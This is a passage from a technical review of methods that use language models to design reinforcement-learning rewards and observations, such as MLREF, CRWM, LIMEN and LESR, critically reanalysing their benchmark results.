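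| Bi-DexHands | 80.1 | 57.8 | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| ManiSkill2 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 44.9% | 79.2% |

Performance fell during the search on only 1% of the Isaac tasks. When Yang and colleagues kept the two loops but let the language model choose the weights, the results were worse than with Bayesian optimization. So the gain came partly from Bayesian optimization, not only from splitting the problem in two.

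### Reusing terms and policies

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, aim to preserve individual reward terms. Their system keeps a pool of named terms, called modules, each with a description of its purpose. In every round the model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, and MLREF builds each reward as a weighted sum of modules from the pool. It produces three versions of the pool per round, trains a policy for each, discards versions that score well below the best result so far, and merges the rest. If it discards all three, it returns to the previous pool and tells the model what failed.

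MLREF bases a module's weight partly on the language model's judgment and partly on whether the module's value rises with the policy's performance during training, allowing for a delay. This correlation is useful but can mislead. In the humanoid example, the height term stayed at about 3.3 while performance climbed, so its correlation would be close to zero even if the term kept the robot on its feet.

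With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MLREF had the highest average on both groups of tasks, though it was the best method on only six of the 17 tasks. On the ten two-handed tasks, its average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 66.4% for Eureka and 65.1% for RF-Agent. On the seven Isaac tasks, its average normalized score was 3.29, compared with 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka.

Opening a cabinet has a large effect on these Isaac averages because the experts' reward for this task rarely works. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, training on that reward scores 0.11, and training on the fitness itself scores 0.04. The normalized score divides by the difference of 0.07, so a method that always opens the cabinet gets 13.7, while scores on the other tasks are mostly between 1 and 2. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to 3 before averaging, but the later studies in the next table did not.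 The averages can be recalculated without the cabinet from the task scores those studies report.

| Method | Gao and colleagues, all tasks | Without cabinet | Chang and colleagues, all tasks | Without cabinet | Liu and colleagues, all tasks | Without cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| REvolve (automatic) | 2.03 | 1.11 | 1.97 | 1.19 | – | – |
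| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 | 2.15 | 1.26 | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| R²E | – | – | 2.49 | 1.36 | – | – |
| MLREF | – | – | – | – | 3.29 | 1.56 |

(The Gao columns are for GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues print an average of 1.85 for REvolve, but their task scores give 1.97.)

With the cabinet task excluded, RF-Agent and R²E keep a modest lead over Eureka in the studies that introduced them. MLREF falls slightly behind Eureka, and so does RF-Agent in Liu and colleagues' tests. Opening the cabinet reliably is a real achievement, but the averages make success on this one task look like a general improvement. URDP's Isaac average includes the same task and may have the same problem.

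Removing parts of MLREF did lower its performance in tests on three other tasks. It kept 73% of its performance on average without the pool, and 53% without the step in which the model analyzes the task and training results before making changes. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced performance to 41% of the original, so on these tasks the choice of model mattered more than any single part of the method.

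All of these systems discard the trained policies and train each new one from scratch. Ma and colleagues had already shown that reusing a policy can help. To make a simulated hand spin a pen, they first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training it on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. A policy trained on the spin from the start didn't complete a single turn, and neither did the first policy without the extra training.

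ROSKA (2025) improves the reward and the policy together during the search, so a new reward only has to improve an existing policy. LaRes (2025) instead reuses experience from a store of recorded steps that its policies share. When the model revises a reward, the system recalculates the rewards of the old steps with the new code. Both methods save training time, but an inherited policy may keep unwanted behavior. For example, an arm that has learned to tip the cube onto its edge may take longer to learn a proper grasp than an untrained one.

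Memory can also include the state variables that earlier rewards used, which Heng and colleagues' system records in a "state execution table."

### Searching without a given fitness function

Every method so far needs someone to supply the fitness function. LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls's system that works from written descriptions, has the language model write it too. The model first reasons about what good behavior looks like, then proposes a measurement, writes code to calculate it from recorded runs, and writes a rule for ranking the candidates. LEARN-Opt does this three times and chooses the best reward in each round by a vote among the three resulting programs.

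Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano and ten complete searches per task. Although only Eureka could use the measures that decided the comparison, the best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the simulator's default reward on three tasks: balancing a pole, running with the Ant robot and opening a cabinet. But averaged over all ten searches, both systems did worse than the default reward on every task, so the best-of-ten result is useful only to someone who can run ten searches and identify the best reward.

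Having the model write the fitness function also removes an independent check. When GPT-4 set the lifting height 2 cm too low, the benchmark's success test could expose the mistake. If GPT-4 had also written the test, it might have repeated the mistake, and the faulty reward would have received a full score.

### A robot that has to jump

*HYPERAGENTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises the program that designs rewards, instead of revising the rewards directly. One part of this program asks a language model for a reward function, and another part edits the whole program, including its own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks promising ones to edit further. It tests the new versions by training a simulated four-legged robot with the reward functions they produce.

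During development, the program wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, it had to write a reward for a new task, raising the robot's torso as high as possible, and it could not revise the reward after training.

The obvious reward is the height of the torso, which is also the fitness measure used in the test. A robot trained on it learns to stand tall. Jumping would raise the torso higher, but the robot has to bend its legs first, which lowers the reward, and its early jumps are likely to fail. As with Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agent, rewarding fitness directly is not the best way to increase it.

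The obvious reward scored 0.348. The rewards from the self-edited programs had a median score of 0.372 over five runs (95% confidence interval 0.355 to 0.436). They almost always taught the robot to jump, which was a large change in behavior for a small gain in score. An earlier system, whose editing instructions people had adapted to the task by hand, had a median of 0.348 and often produced robots that only stood tall. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

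The program needed both the archive and the ability to edit its own editing procedure. The median was 0.116 without the archive and 0.213 without the ability to edit the procedure. The initial version had scored only 0.060, because most of its rewards either referred to nonexistent variables or failed to train a useful policy. Over 100 rounds of editing, the program built up its own notes on which state variables were valid, the environment's limits and how to scale the terms, and its rewards no longer failed to compile.

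## Choosing which state variables the reward uses

A reward can use only the state variables its code reads. If the code never reads a cube's height, adjusting the reward's weights won't teach an arm to lift the cube. An environment with 20 named variables has 4,845 possible sets of four, but a full Eureka search trains on at most 80 rewards. Heng and colleagues therefore treat the choice of variables as a separate search. Their method keeps Eureka's loop of five rounds with 16 rewards each, but changes the information the model gets from earlier rounds.

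### Changing variables and operations in turn

A reward observation space combines state variables with operations on them. Take the reward

r = 1 − tanh(10d) + 5h

where d is the distance from hand to cube and h the cube's height. Its variables are the hand's position and the cube's position. Its operations are the subtraction that gives d, the tanh, the factor 5 and the sum. Replacing tanh(10d) with d² changes only the operations, and adding the contact forces on the fingers changes the variables.

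Eureka lets the model change both at once, so when a score rises, nobody can tell which change helped. Heng and colleagues separate them. The model designs the first round freely, and each later round follows a rule:

```
if the round number is odd, or the last winner's success < τ:
    choose different state variables
else:
    keep the variables and write new operations
```

Rounds 3 and 5 therefore always explore new variables. Rounds 2 and 4 refine the operations, but only if the previous round's best reward did well enough to be worth refining. (This numbering follows their example of grasping a block. The printed formula could also be read the other way round.)

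The threshold τ is set for each task as the average success rate of 16 working rewards that the model writes without feedback. If that average is 0.3, a winning reward with a success rate of 0.5 goes through a round of refinement. If the winning reward's success rate is only 0.2, the model goes back to choosing variables.

The prompt also changes with the type of round. It includes the winner's full code in refinement rounds, but only the first and last lines in variable-selection rounds. Those lines normally name the function's inputs and return the total. Heng and colleagues hide the rest because a model shown a mediocre reward tends to write a similar one.

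### Crediting variables with success

The prompt also contains the state execution table, which summarizes all earlier rounds. For each state variable, the table lists how many rewards have used it and how much success has been credited to it. After each training run, the system divides the policy's success rate equally among the variables in the reward and adds each share to that variable's total. It leaves out rewards that failed to run. The prompt encourages the model to prefer variables with high credit and few uses.

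The table stays the same length however many rounds it covers, so it uses fewer tokens than resending old code. Some memory beyond the last round seems to help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 changes to methods like Eureka and found only four that clearly improved results, including a history of four turns in the prompt.

Credit in this table can mislead. Suppose reward A for lifting a cube uses the hand's position, the cube's position, the contact force on the fingers, and the position of a second cube that has nothing to do with the task. The policy trained with it succeeds in 80% of trials, so each of the four variables gets 0.2 credit. Reward B uses only the positions of the hand and the first cube, and its policy succeeds in 40% of trials, so each of those two variables gets another 0.2.

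| Variable | Uses | Credit from A | Credit from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cube position | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Contact force | 1 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Second cube's position | 1 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |

Contact force may account for the entire difference between 40% and 80%, but it has no more credit than the second cube, which appeared in a successful reward without contributing to its success. All four variables have the same credit per use, 0.2. Since the prompt favors variables with few uses, it encourages trying the second cube again as much as trying contact force.

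More data can separate the totals for contact force and the second cube, but only if some reward leaves the second cube out. If a reward C uses the hand, the first cube and contact force, and also reaches 80%, each of the three gains 0.27. This brings contact force to 0.47, while the second cube stays at 0.2. Comparing A with C directly would show that the second cube adds nothing, because removing it left the success rate unchanged. The table doesn't allow this comparison because it stores only totals, not which variables appeared together.

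Equal division also gives too little credit to variables that are useful only in combination. If a reward uses eight variables and its policy succeeds 80% of the time, each variable receives 0.1. B's variables each received 0.2, although B's policy succeeded only 40% of the time.

The correlations MLREF uses to weight its terms can mislead in a similar way. Like Heng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also favor terms the search has rarely used.

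### When the description and the success code disagree

Different people often write the instruction and the success code. Suppose a user asks for the cube to be lifted by 20 cm, while an expert's code tests whether its centre is 20 cm above the table. The centre starts 2 cm above the table, so the code accepts a lift of 18 cm. The model writes rewards for the user's goal, but the search uses the expert's code to choose among them.

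To remove such conflicts, Heng and colleagues use a second GPT-4 conversation before the search begins. They give it the instruction, the success code and the environment, and it fills in a template with four parts: the robots and objects in the scene, the goal state of the objects, the starting conditions, and what may happen after the goal is reached. The model that writes rewards is given the completed template but never the success code, though details from the code, such as an exact target height, can reach it through the template. Heng and colleagues also gave the competing methods the reconciled descriptions, so this advantage should not distort the comparison.

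When a new task has no success code, GPT-4 writes that code too, using the description and code of another task in the same environment as an example. Heng and colleagues call the generated success code expert-level, but their experiments do not measure how often it is correct. It may contain errors, since some of the model-written success checks in *SEES* were wrong.

If the expert's success code is wrong, reconciliation can hide the mistake. The formula for this step produces only a new description, so the code appears to take precedence in a conflict. In the cube example, the template would give a height of 20 cm as the goal. The model would write a reward for that height, the search would select it, and the table would credit its variables, all based on the same faulty test. Reconciliation would also remove the mismatch between the user's request and the code, which could have alerted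 someone to the mistake. Showing the completed template to the user would be an easy safeguard.

Descriptions can also be wrong. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 20 two-handed tasks that Heng and colleagues used, and describes "DoorCloseInward" as opening a closed door and "DoorOpenInward" as closing an open one. A language model can make a name and a description match, but it can't tell from these alone which one the user meant.

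### Results on two-handed tasks

Heng and colleagues compared their method with Eureka and L2R on the 20 tasks of the Bi-DexHands benchmark, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They left out the nine Isaac Gym tasks, which have few state variables and which Eureka already handles well. They trained five policies on each final reward and averaged the highest success rate each policy reached during training.

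The method beat Eureka on nine tasks, matched it on five that were either very easy or very hard, and did slightly worse on six. The six were pushing blocks, lifting a pot, reorienting objects, closing a door outward, and two tasks in which the hands throw objects to each other. This count is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good methods would split the 15 untied tasks at least this unevenly about 61% of the time.

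The tests of individual parts are more informative, though they cover only four tasks. The reconciled description alone improved results marginally. Adding the state execution table raised success at closing the door outward from 0.37 to 0.59, still well below Eureka's 0.96, and the model also used the variables more evenly. Alternating between variables and operations made a larger difference on this task. With τ fixed at 0.1, the method scored 1.00 on the door task and 0.54 on CatchAbreast, a throwing task where Eureka scored 0.50.

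The final version replaced the fixed threshold τ with a separate one for each task. It did much better at stacking blocks (0.35) and opening a pen (0.80), but fell below Eureka again on the door and throwing tasks. The method is therefore sensitive to τ, and neither way of setting it was best on all four tasks.

Heng and colleagues attribute the six losses to thresholds that were too high, which made the model spend too many rounds choosing variables and too few improving the operations. This is plausible but a little puzzling, because the best of 16 rewards should rarely score below the average of 16 others. It could happen if a change of variables made a whole round worse. They found the better threshold on tasks where they already knew the method had fallen short, so that threshold still needs to be tested on new tasks. They suggest a future version could search for τ automatically.

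### Variables that accompany success without causing it

The second cube in the example seemed useful because it appeared in a successful reward. A variable can also be misleading if it changes whenever the robot succeeds but rewarding it does not produce success. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in rewards that neural networks learn from comparisons of recorded runs.

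In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so the distance shrank together with the signed difference in position. Unlike the distance, the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The network learned to reward a low signed difference, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

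The learned rewards looked excellent until the robots trained on them. Each had learned from 52,326 comparisons and was then tested on new ones.

| Task | Comparisons judged correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

During training, the robot encounters situations that the recordings did not cover, where the misleading variable no longer correlates with success. In the reaching task, the joint angles and speeds had no effect on the true reward. The trained policy improved as Tien and colleagues removed more of these inputs.

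Reward code can have the same fault. Yang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind URDP, give two examples from the two-handed tasks. In one, a language model rewarded the upward speed of a pot that the hands had to lift. Speed accompanies lifting, but it fluctuates so much during contact that the agent learned nothing. In the other, the model rewarded a pair of scissors for being open, and the agent held them slightly open to collect the reward without finishing the task. Yang and colleagues describe both as causal confounding. A simpler explanation for the scissors example could be that the code gave too much reward for partial progress.

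### Learning a causal graph from changes in weights

To separate causes from companions, Yang and colleagues keep the terms of a reward, change the weights and train a new policy each time. Their system, the Causal Reward World Model (CRWM), uses the results to build a graph of which reward terms affect success. They print some of the data for one set of four terms:

| Weight on holding | Weight on grasping | Weight on rotation | Weight on position | Fitness |
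|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.420 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.463 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.382 |

In this order, each row differs from the one above it in a single weight. Increasing the weight on holding changed the fitness little, while increasing the weight on grasping doubled it. Increasing the weight on position raised the fitness at first and then lowered it. A graph with one strength per link cannot represent that pattern. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so the small differences may be chance. Still, this is better evidence about grasping than the state execution table, because the other terms stayed the same.

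The terms come from rewards that Eureka and URDP wrote for 14 of the 20 tasks. Yang and colleagues give equivalent terms a common name so that results from different tasks can contribute to the same graph. For example, `pot_position` and `scissors_position` both become `object_position`. About 140 rewards, each trained with 30 sets of weights, give 4,200 training runs. LimiX, a model pretrained to infer causes and effects from tables of data, turns the results into a first graph. Each link in the graph has a source, a target and a strength, and one node is the fitness score.

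This first graph contains errors because it rests only on final scores. CRWM corrects it with step-by-step recordings of the same policies, by fitting link strengths that predict the variables at each step from their values one step earlier. Some effects occur only in certain situations, for instance when a ball touches a hand, so the strength of a link in state s is

M · (1 + m(s))

where M is its lasting strength and m(s) an adjustment that a neural network computes. If M is 0.4 and m(s) is 0.5 during contact, the strength rises to 0.6. If M is 0, the link stays absent in every situation. The fitting also penalizes departures from the first graph, most heavily for its strongest links, and rules out circular chains of causes. Afterwards CRWM keeps M and discards m. In a catching task, this step removed a false entry for the ball's velocity and added a missing one for impact.

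The causal evidence comes mainly from the changes in weights, because good prediction does not prove causation. Yang and colleagues also prove that a graph whose strengths vary predicts better than one with fixed strengths, but their proof assumes that the variation is independent of the state. The proof therefore does not cover contact, the case that motivated the method, because contact depends on where the ball and the hand are.

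For a new task, CRWM sorts the links into strong and weak groups and lists the strong ones in the prompt. The language model must give a coefficient of zero to any term that has no path to the fitness score. It then picks the terms that suit the task, uses the link strengths as a rough guide to their weights, and writes the reward without feedback from training.

### How well the causal graph works

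Yang and colleagues tested CRWM on the six tasks they had kept out of the graph, using DeepSeek-V3 for every method. CRWM's rewards led to an average success rate of 0.85, including 0.87 for lifting the pot and 0.92 for throwing two objects at once. On those two tasks, CRWM beat Eureka and matched URDP, although both of those methods had revised their rewards over several rounds. Without the graph, DeepSeek-V3's rewards led to a success rate near zero on the pot-lifting task.

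CRWM avoids revising rewards but still trains policies to compare them. In the tests, the model wrote 16 candidate rewards for each task, and nobody can know which is best before training policies on them.

Removing parts of the system had large effects:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full CRWM | 0.85 |
| First graph imposed without corrections | 0.38 |
| No first graph | 0.36 |
| Fixed link strengths | 0.35 |
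| Graph guessed by the language model | 0.09 |

In the last version, the language model inferred the graph from the task description and the list of variables. The result suggests that general knowledge is unreliable for deciding which terms a reward can omit. Under the rule about zero coefficients, a single link missing from the graph can delete a term that the agent needs.

The graph also transferred to a different kind of robot. Yang and colleagues built a graph from all 20 two-handed tasks and used it to write rewards for single-arm robots in ManiSkill2. The success rates were 64% for picking up a cube, 89% for opening a cabinet door and 80% for turning a faucet.

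The physical robot experiment used CRWM's rewards only to score recordings. For each of three tasks, people steered the robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts, giving 625 success-failure pairs per task. On average, CRWM's rewards scored the success higher in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without the graph. Guessing would give 50%. Tien and colleagues found that a reward can rank recordings almost perfectly and still train a bad policy.

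The share of reward failures caused by misleading variables is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's gave the agent no useful signal, and that another 10.4% and 4.7%, respectively, produced high rewards even though the agent failed the task. They identified these failures from training curves and attributed them to a lack of causal structure, but a wrong unit or a badly scaled term can produce the same curves.

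The 4,200 training runs took roughly 50 hours on eight A800 graphics processors, and each round of revision takes about an hour on the same hardware. Since Eureka needed four such rounds per task, CRWM would start saving time after about 13 new tasks. It would start saving training runs after about 66, because four rounds of 16 rewards use only 64 runs per task. Using fewer than 30 sets of weights per reward would reduce the number of runs, but success fell when Yang and colleagues tried 20 and 10.

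The graph also covers only the terms in its pool. CRWM would need new variables and new training runs to handle tasks that involve flowing liquid or soft materials.

### Choosing variables when the causes are known

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) shows how to choose reward variables when the designer already knows how the variables affect each other and doesn't have to estimate a graph. Each variable has a score for how undesirable it is to include, based for example on the effort of measuring it. A variable counts as covered if the reward includes it or if all of its direct causes are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total score that covers everything the designer cares about.

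For example, detecting a grasp might cost 5 because it requires force sensors. Suppose a grasp has two direct causes, the hand being at the cube and the fingers being closed, and each costs 1 to measure. The lowest-cost choice is then to reward those two causes, for a total of 2. This works only if the two causes together guarantee a grasp. If the cube is slippery, the arm can receive the full reward while the cube slides out of its fingers.

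## Designing the agent's observations together with its reward

The variables in the reward code are used only during training. Once training ends, the policy acts on its observations. The methods described so far leave these observations as the benchmark's designers wrote them. If they omit the cube's position, the arm cannot learn where to reach, even with a perfect reward for lifting the cube.

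### What a reward cannot supply

Suppose the cube starts to the left or right of the arm with equal probability, and the observation contains only the arm's joint positions and speeds. The reward code reads the simulator's state, so it correctly gives 1 for every lift. But both starting positions produce the same observation, so the policy has to begin the same way for both. If there is time for only one attempt, the arm will succeed in at most half of episodes, whatever the reward.

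With more time, the arm could try the left side and then the right, but the policy would need memory of the first attempt. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to use a recurrent neural network that retains information from earlier observations. This helps only if an earlier observation contained a clue, such as the fingers closing completely because nothing was between them.

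An observation can also contain all the necessary information in a form that is hard to learn from. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a target in a maze. The original observation contains the coordinates of the agent and the target. Adding the distance between them made the agent learn faster, even though the distance can be calculated from the coordinates.

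### Two programs, one search

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, treat the observations and the reward as a single design problem. They call the pair (φ, R) an interface:

o = φ(s) and r = R(s, a, s′).

The mapping φ turns the simulator's state s into the observation o, and R computes the reward from the state, the action a and the next state s′. The goal is to find

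(φ*, R*) ∈ argmax E[F(A(φ, R))],

where A again trains a policy and F scores its behavior. This optimization has two levels. The inner level trains a policy with φ and R held fixed, and the outer level changes φ and R to raise the policy's score. Eureka and its successors work on the same problem with φ fixed.

The main argument for changing both the observation and the reward is that a flaw in either can hide the value of the other. The policy fails if the reward is too sparse to learn from, however well φ describes the scene, and it also fails if it can't locate the object, however well R is shaped. A search that changes only one of them may therefore give every candidate a score of zero. The drawbacks are a larger search space and the difficulty of assigning credit, which led Heng and colleagues to change variables and operations in turn.

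Their system, LIMEN, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both programs as Python functions. One returns the observation, a list of up to 512 numbers, and the other returns the reward. In outline, the search works like this:

```
archive = the first pair of programs
repeat 30 times:
    parent = a pair from the archive
    write a new pair, given the parent, the best pairs
        so far and recent failures
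    if the new pair passes validation:
        train 3 policies on it from scratch
        fitness = their average success rate
        store the pair in its archive cell if it is the best there
return the pair with the highest fitness
```

Validation includes the usual checks on syntax, execution and output shapes. On some tasks, a candidate must also reach a success rate of 1% to 5% in a shortened training run. The prompt includes advice to redesign completely if the parent's success rate is 0%, and to simplify if it is above 90%.

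The archive is a grid of cells. One axis is the size of the observation, in ranges such as 1–50 and 51–100 numbers. The other is the complexity of the reward code, measured by the number of elements in its syntax tree. A pair with ten observed numbers and a short reward therefore doesn't compete with one that has 200 numbers and a long reward, and both can become parents. But 30 candidates typically fill 15 to 20 cells, an average of 1.5 to 2 per cell, so the archive rejects little and is mainly a record of what the search has tried.

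### A reward that pays for waiting

In the easiest of the five test tasks, an agent in a 9 × 9 grid has 80 steps to pick up a blue pyramid. LIMEN's winning observation has 174 numbers, including the agent's position and direction, the offset to the pyramid, the elapsed time and a map of the surrounding 7 × 7 cells. The accompanying reward gives 10 for picking up the pyramid, 0.5 for each cell of progress towards it, 0.5 for arriving next to it and 1 for every step spent facing it, and subtracts 0.005 per step.

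Jaswal and colleagues write that this shaping preserves the optimal policy, but the bonus for facing the pyramid does not have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee requires. Standing in front of the pyramid for about ten steps earns as much as picking it up. If the episode ends at the pickup, the best policy under this reward is to wait until time has almost run out, and the observation includes the clock an agent would need to do this. The agents succeeded 99% of the time, but success meant only picking up the pyramid within 80 steps, so this figure does not show whether they waited.

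### Results on five tasks

In the medium grid task, the agent must place a yellow pyramid next to a green square. In the hard one, set in a 13 × 13 grid with four rooms, the agent must pick up a pyramid that turns into a ball and put the ball next to a hexagon. The other two tasks use simulated robots. A robot arm must follow a moving target for 500 steps with an average error below 2 cm. A four-legged robot must stay on its feet for 500 steps despite random pushes, and remain within 10 cm of its starting point on average.

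Jaswal and colleagues compared joint search with two restricted versions. Observation-only search changes φ but keeps a sparse reward, and reward-only search changes R but keeps the default observations. They then retrained the best result of each search ten times from scratch.

| Task | Joint, during search | Joint, retrained | Best restricted search, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | 99% | 99% | 100% (observations) |
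| Medium grid | 97% | 99% | 99% (observations) |
| Hard grid | 76% | 85% | 33% (observations) |
| Arm tracking | 67% | 45% | 70% (reward) |
| Push recovery | 55% | 48% | 44% (reward) |

(For the hard grid and push recovery, the graphs give the scores without saying which search each belongs to, but the rest of the results leaves little doubt.)

The retrained scores are more reliable than the search scores. Each search score averages only three training runs, and the highest of 30 such averages is likely to be partly luck. On the two robot tasks, where retraining used the same number of steps as the search, the scores fell by 22 and 7 percentage points. The scores on the medium and hard grids rose, probably because the agents were retrained for more steps.

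Each restricted search failed badly on at least one task. Reward-only search reached 19% on the medium grid and 1% on the hard one, and observation-only search reached 0% on arm tracking. Jaswal and colleagues conclude that observations limit performance on the grid tasks and rewards limit it on the robot tasks. In either case, improving the other component achieves little until the limiting one improves.

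They also had the model write 30 interfaces for each of four tasks without any feedback, and trained three policies on each interface. The average success rates were 2.1% on the medium grid, 0.8% on the hard grid, 10.9% on arm tracking and 21.5% on push recovery. Each of LIMEN's winners is the best of 30, so the fair comparison is with the best interface written without feedback, which still fell far short of the winner on every task. Feedback from training clearly helped, as it did for Eureka.

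The interfaces also kept some of their value when the task changed. With new policies trained on the changed tasks, success at arm tracking fell from 54% to 45% when the target moved faster and to 30% when it moved over a larger area. Doubling the force of the pushes reduced push recovery from 50% to 18%. (These tests used five training runs each, which is why the starting figures differ from those in the table.)

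### Is joint design better?

Jaswal and colleagues show that neither restricted search is safe on its own, but a designer could run both and keep the better result. Based on the figures in the table, this would average 69% over the five tasks, compared with 75% for joint search. Without the hard grid, it would average 78%, compared with 73% for joint search, so the advantage of joint search comes almost entirely from that one task.

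The search is also least reliable on that task. The main results come from one search per task, but Jaswal and colleagues ran five searches on each grid task. On the easy and medium grids, all five found interfaces with success rates of at least 87%. On the hard grid, the search used in the main results reached 76%, another reached 69%, and the other three never passed 10%. The five average less than 35%, about the same as the 33% from observation-only search. Jaswal and colleagues report no repeats of the restricted searches, so the gap between 85% and 33% could be due to chance differences between searches. They also report no repeat searches for the robot tasks.

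In arm tracking, joint search could have found the reward-only solution but didn't. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint interface's observation, with 94 numbers, was too complicated, and they suggest penalizing large observations. Their explanation is plausible because the policy was a small network with only 32 units per layer. Joint search may also have missed the solution because it had to use the same 30 candidates to search for two programs. An older alternative to penalizing large observations is to test each input and remove those that don't help. *Observation Space Matters* (2020) took this approach and found that a robot's height and its recent actions were useful inputs, but that contact signals did not speed up learning.

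One of LIMEN's improvements shows how hard it is to tell whether a change to the reward or to the observation caused a gain. In push recovery, an early reward gave credit for returning to the starting point only when the robot was upright. A later version removed this condition, and success rose from 32% to 55%. Jaswal and colleagues attribute the gain to the reward, but the new interface also described the robot's position at several scales and relative to its own body. Testing the new reward with the old observation would have separated the two effects.

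### Observations the robot may not have

LIMEN's programs can read everything in the simulator. This is often harmless for a reward, because a robot no longer needs its reward after training. But a deployed robot has to compute φ at every step, so anything φ reads must also be available outside the simulator.

Several of the winning observations would fail this test. For push recovery, φ includes the exact force of the current push. For arm tracking, it uses the parameters of the formula that moves the target to calculate where the target will be up to 1.6 seconds later. An arm following a real object would have to estimate the object's motion from sensor data.

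Privileged information also complicates the result for the grid tasks. By default, the agent sees 7 × 7 cells around it, while LIMEN's φ scans the whole grid for the relevant objects. In the hard task, this can reveal a pyramid in another room. Jaswal and colleagues attribute the failure of reward-only search to the lack of structure in the default observation, but the agent may have been unable to see the object. Restricting φ to the 7 × 7 view would show how much of the gain comes from better structure. Language models can write useful features under this restriction. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a model's code checks a single cell of such a view for a key or a locked door directly ahead.

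In the grid tasks, the reward may carry privileged information as well. The policy network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so a reward for moving closer to a hidden pyramid can guide the agent to it. An agent that relied on this signal would still need the reward code after training.

LIMEN, like most of the reward searches, needs a success measure supplied from outside. This matters more when the model writes both the observation program and the reward program, because the success measure is then the only part of the learning problem that expresses what the designer wants.

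### Features from the existing state

LESR, a system by Wang and colleagues, avoids the problem of privileged information by having GPT-4 write a function that calculates new features from the numbers the policy already receives. LESR adds these features to the observation. GPT-4 also writes an extra reward based on the features, and LESR adds this reward to the environment's own.

LESR judges a feature by estimating its Lipschitz constant with respect to the reward. For pairs of recorded states, it divides the difference in reward by the difference in the feature, and takes the largest ratio. If two states differ by 0.01 in the feature and by 1 in reward, the constant is at least 100. A low constant means that the reward changes gradually with the feature, which should make the value of a state easier for a network to learn. For the four-legged Ant robot, the constant was 560 for the original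 state and 168 for GPT-4's features. However, the measure depends on units, so multiplying a feature by 10 divides its constant by 10 without making the feature more informative.

Tests with each part removed show the same split as LIMEN's results. The figures are average success rates over five training runs.

| Task | Original | Features only | Extra reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object to a target | 7% | 78% | 6% | 91% |
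| Ant in an open maze | 0% | 0% | 15% | 17% |
| Ant in a large maze | 0% | 0% | 6% | 7% |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 53% | 46% | 63% | 88% |
| Hammering with a robot hand | 28% | 22% | 29% | 53% |

The pushing task is the best evidence that observations can limit learning even when no information is missing. GPT-4's features only rearranged what the policy could already see, yet success rose from 7% to 78%. Wang and colleagues also tested Eureka's rewards on this task, and success stayed at 7%. The maze tasks needed a better reward instead. The two hand tasks seem to need both, though their results varied widely between runs. Adding a reward to the features can also hurt performance, as when the Ant robot's running score was 5,359 with the features alone and 4,343 with both.

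LESR found its features and rewards using the learning algorithm TD3, but they also worked with other algorithms on some tasks. On the pushing task, they raised success from 6% to 81% with PPO and from 6% to 59% with SAC. On the hammering task, success with PPO stayed at about 1%. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that LESR cannot help when the original state lacks information the task requires.

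### Several agents with partial views

Missing information is a particular problem for teams, because each agent usually sees only part of the situation. In *LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025), the model o3-mini writes both a reward function and an observation function for such teams. The reward combines a term for the team with one for each agent's contribution. In each of four rounds, LERO trains a team on each candidate, selects the best candidates and has the model improve them.

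They tested it on two navigation games, each with three learning algorithms. In one game, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In the other, each of two agents has to guide its partner to the right landmark. The table shows the share of landmarks covered for the versions that went through all four rounds.

| Game and algorithm | Original | Reward only | Observations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
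| Covering landmarks, MAPPO | 24% | 32% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Covering landmarks, VDN | 38% | 36.6% | 58% | 58% |
| Covering landmarks, QMIX | 24% | 34.6% | 34% | 48% |
| Guiding a partner, MAPPO | 23% | 24% | 36% | 36% |
| Guiding a partner, VDN | 23% | 38% | – | 83% |
| Guiding a partner, QMIX | 29% | 31.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% |

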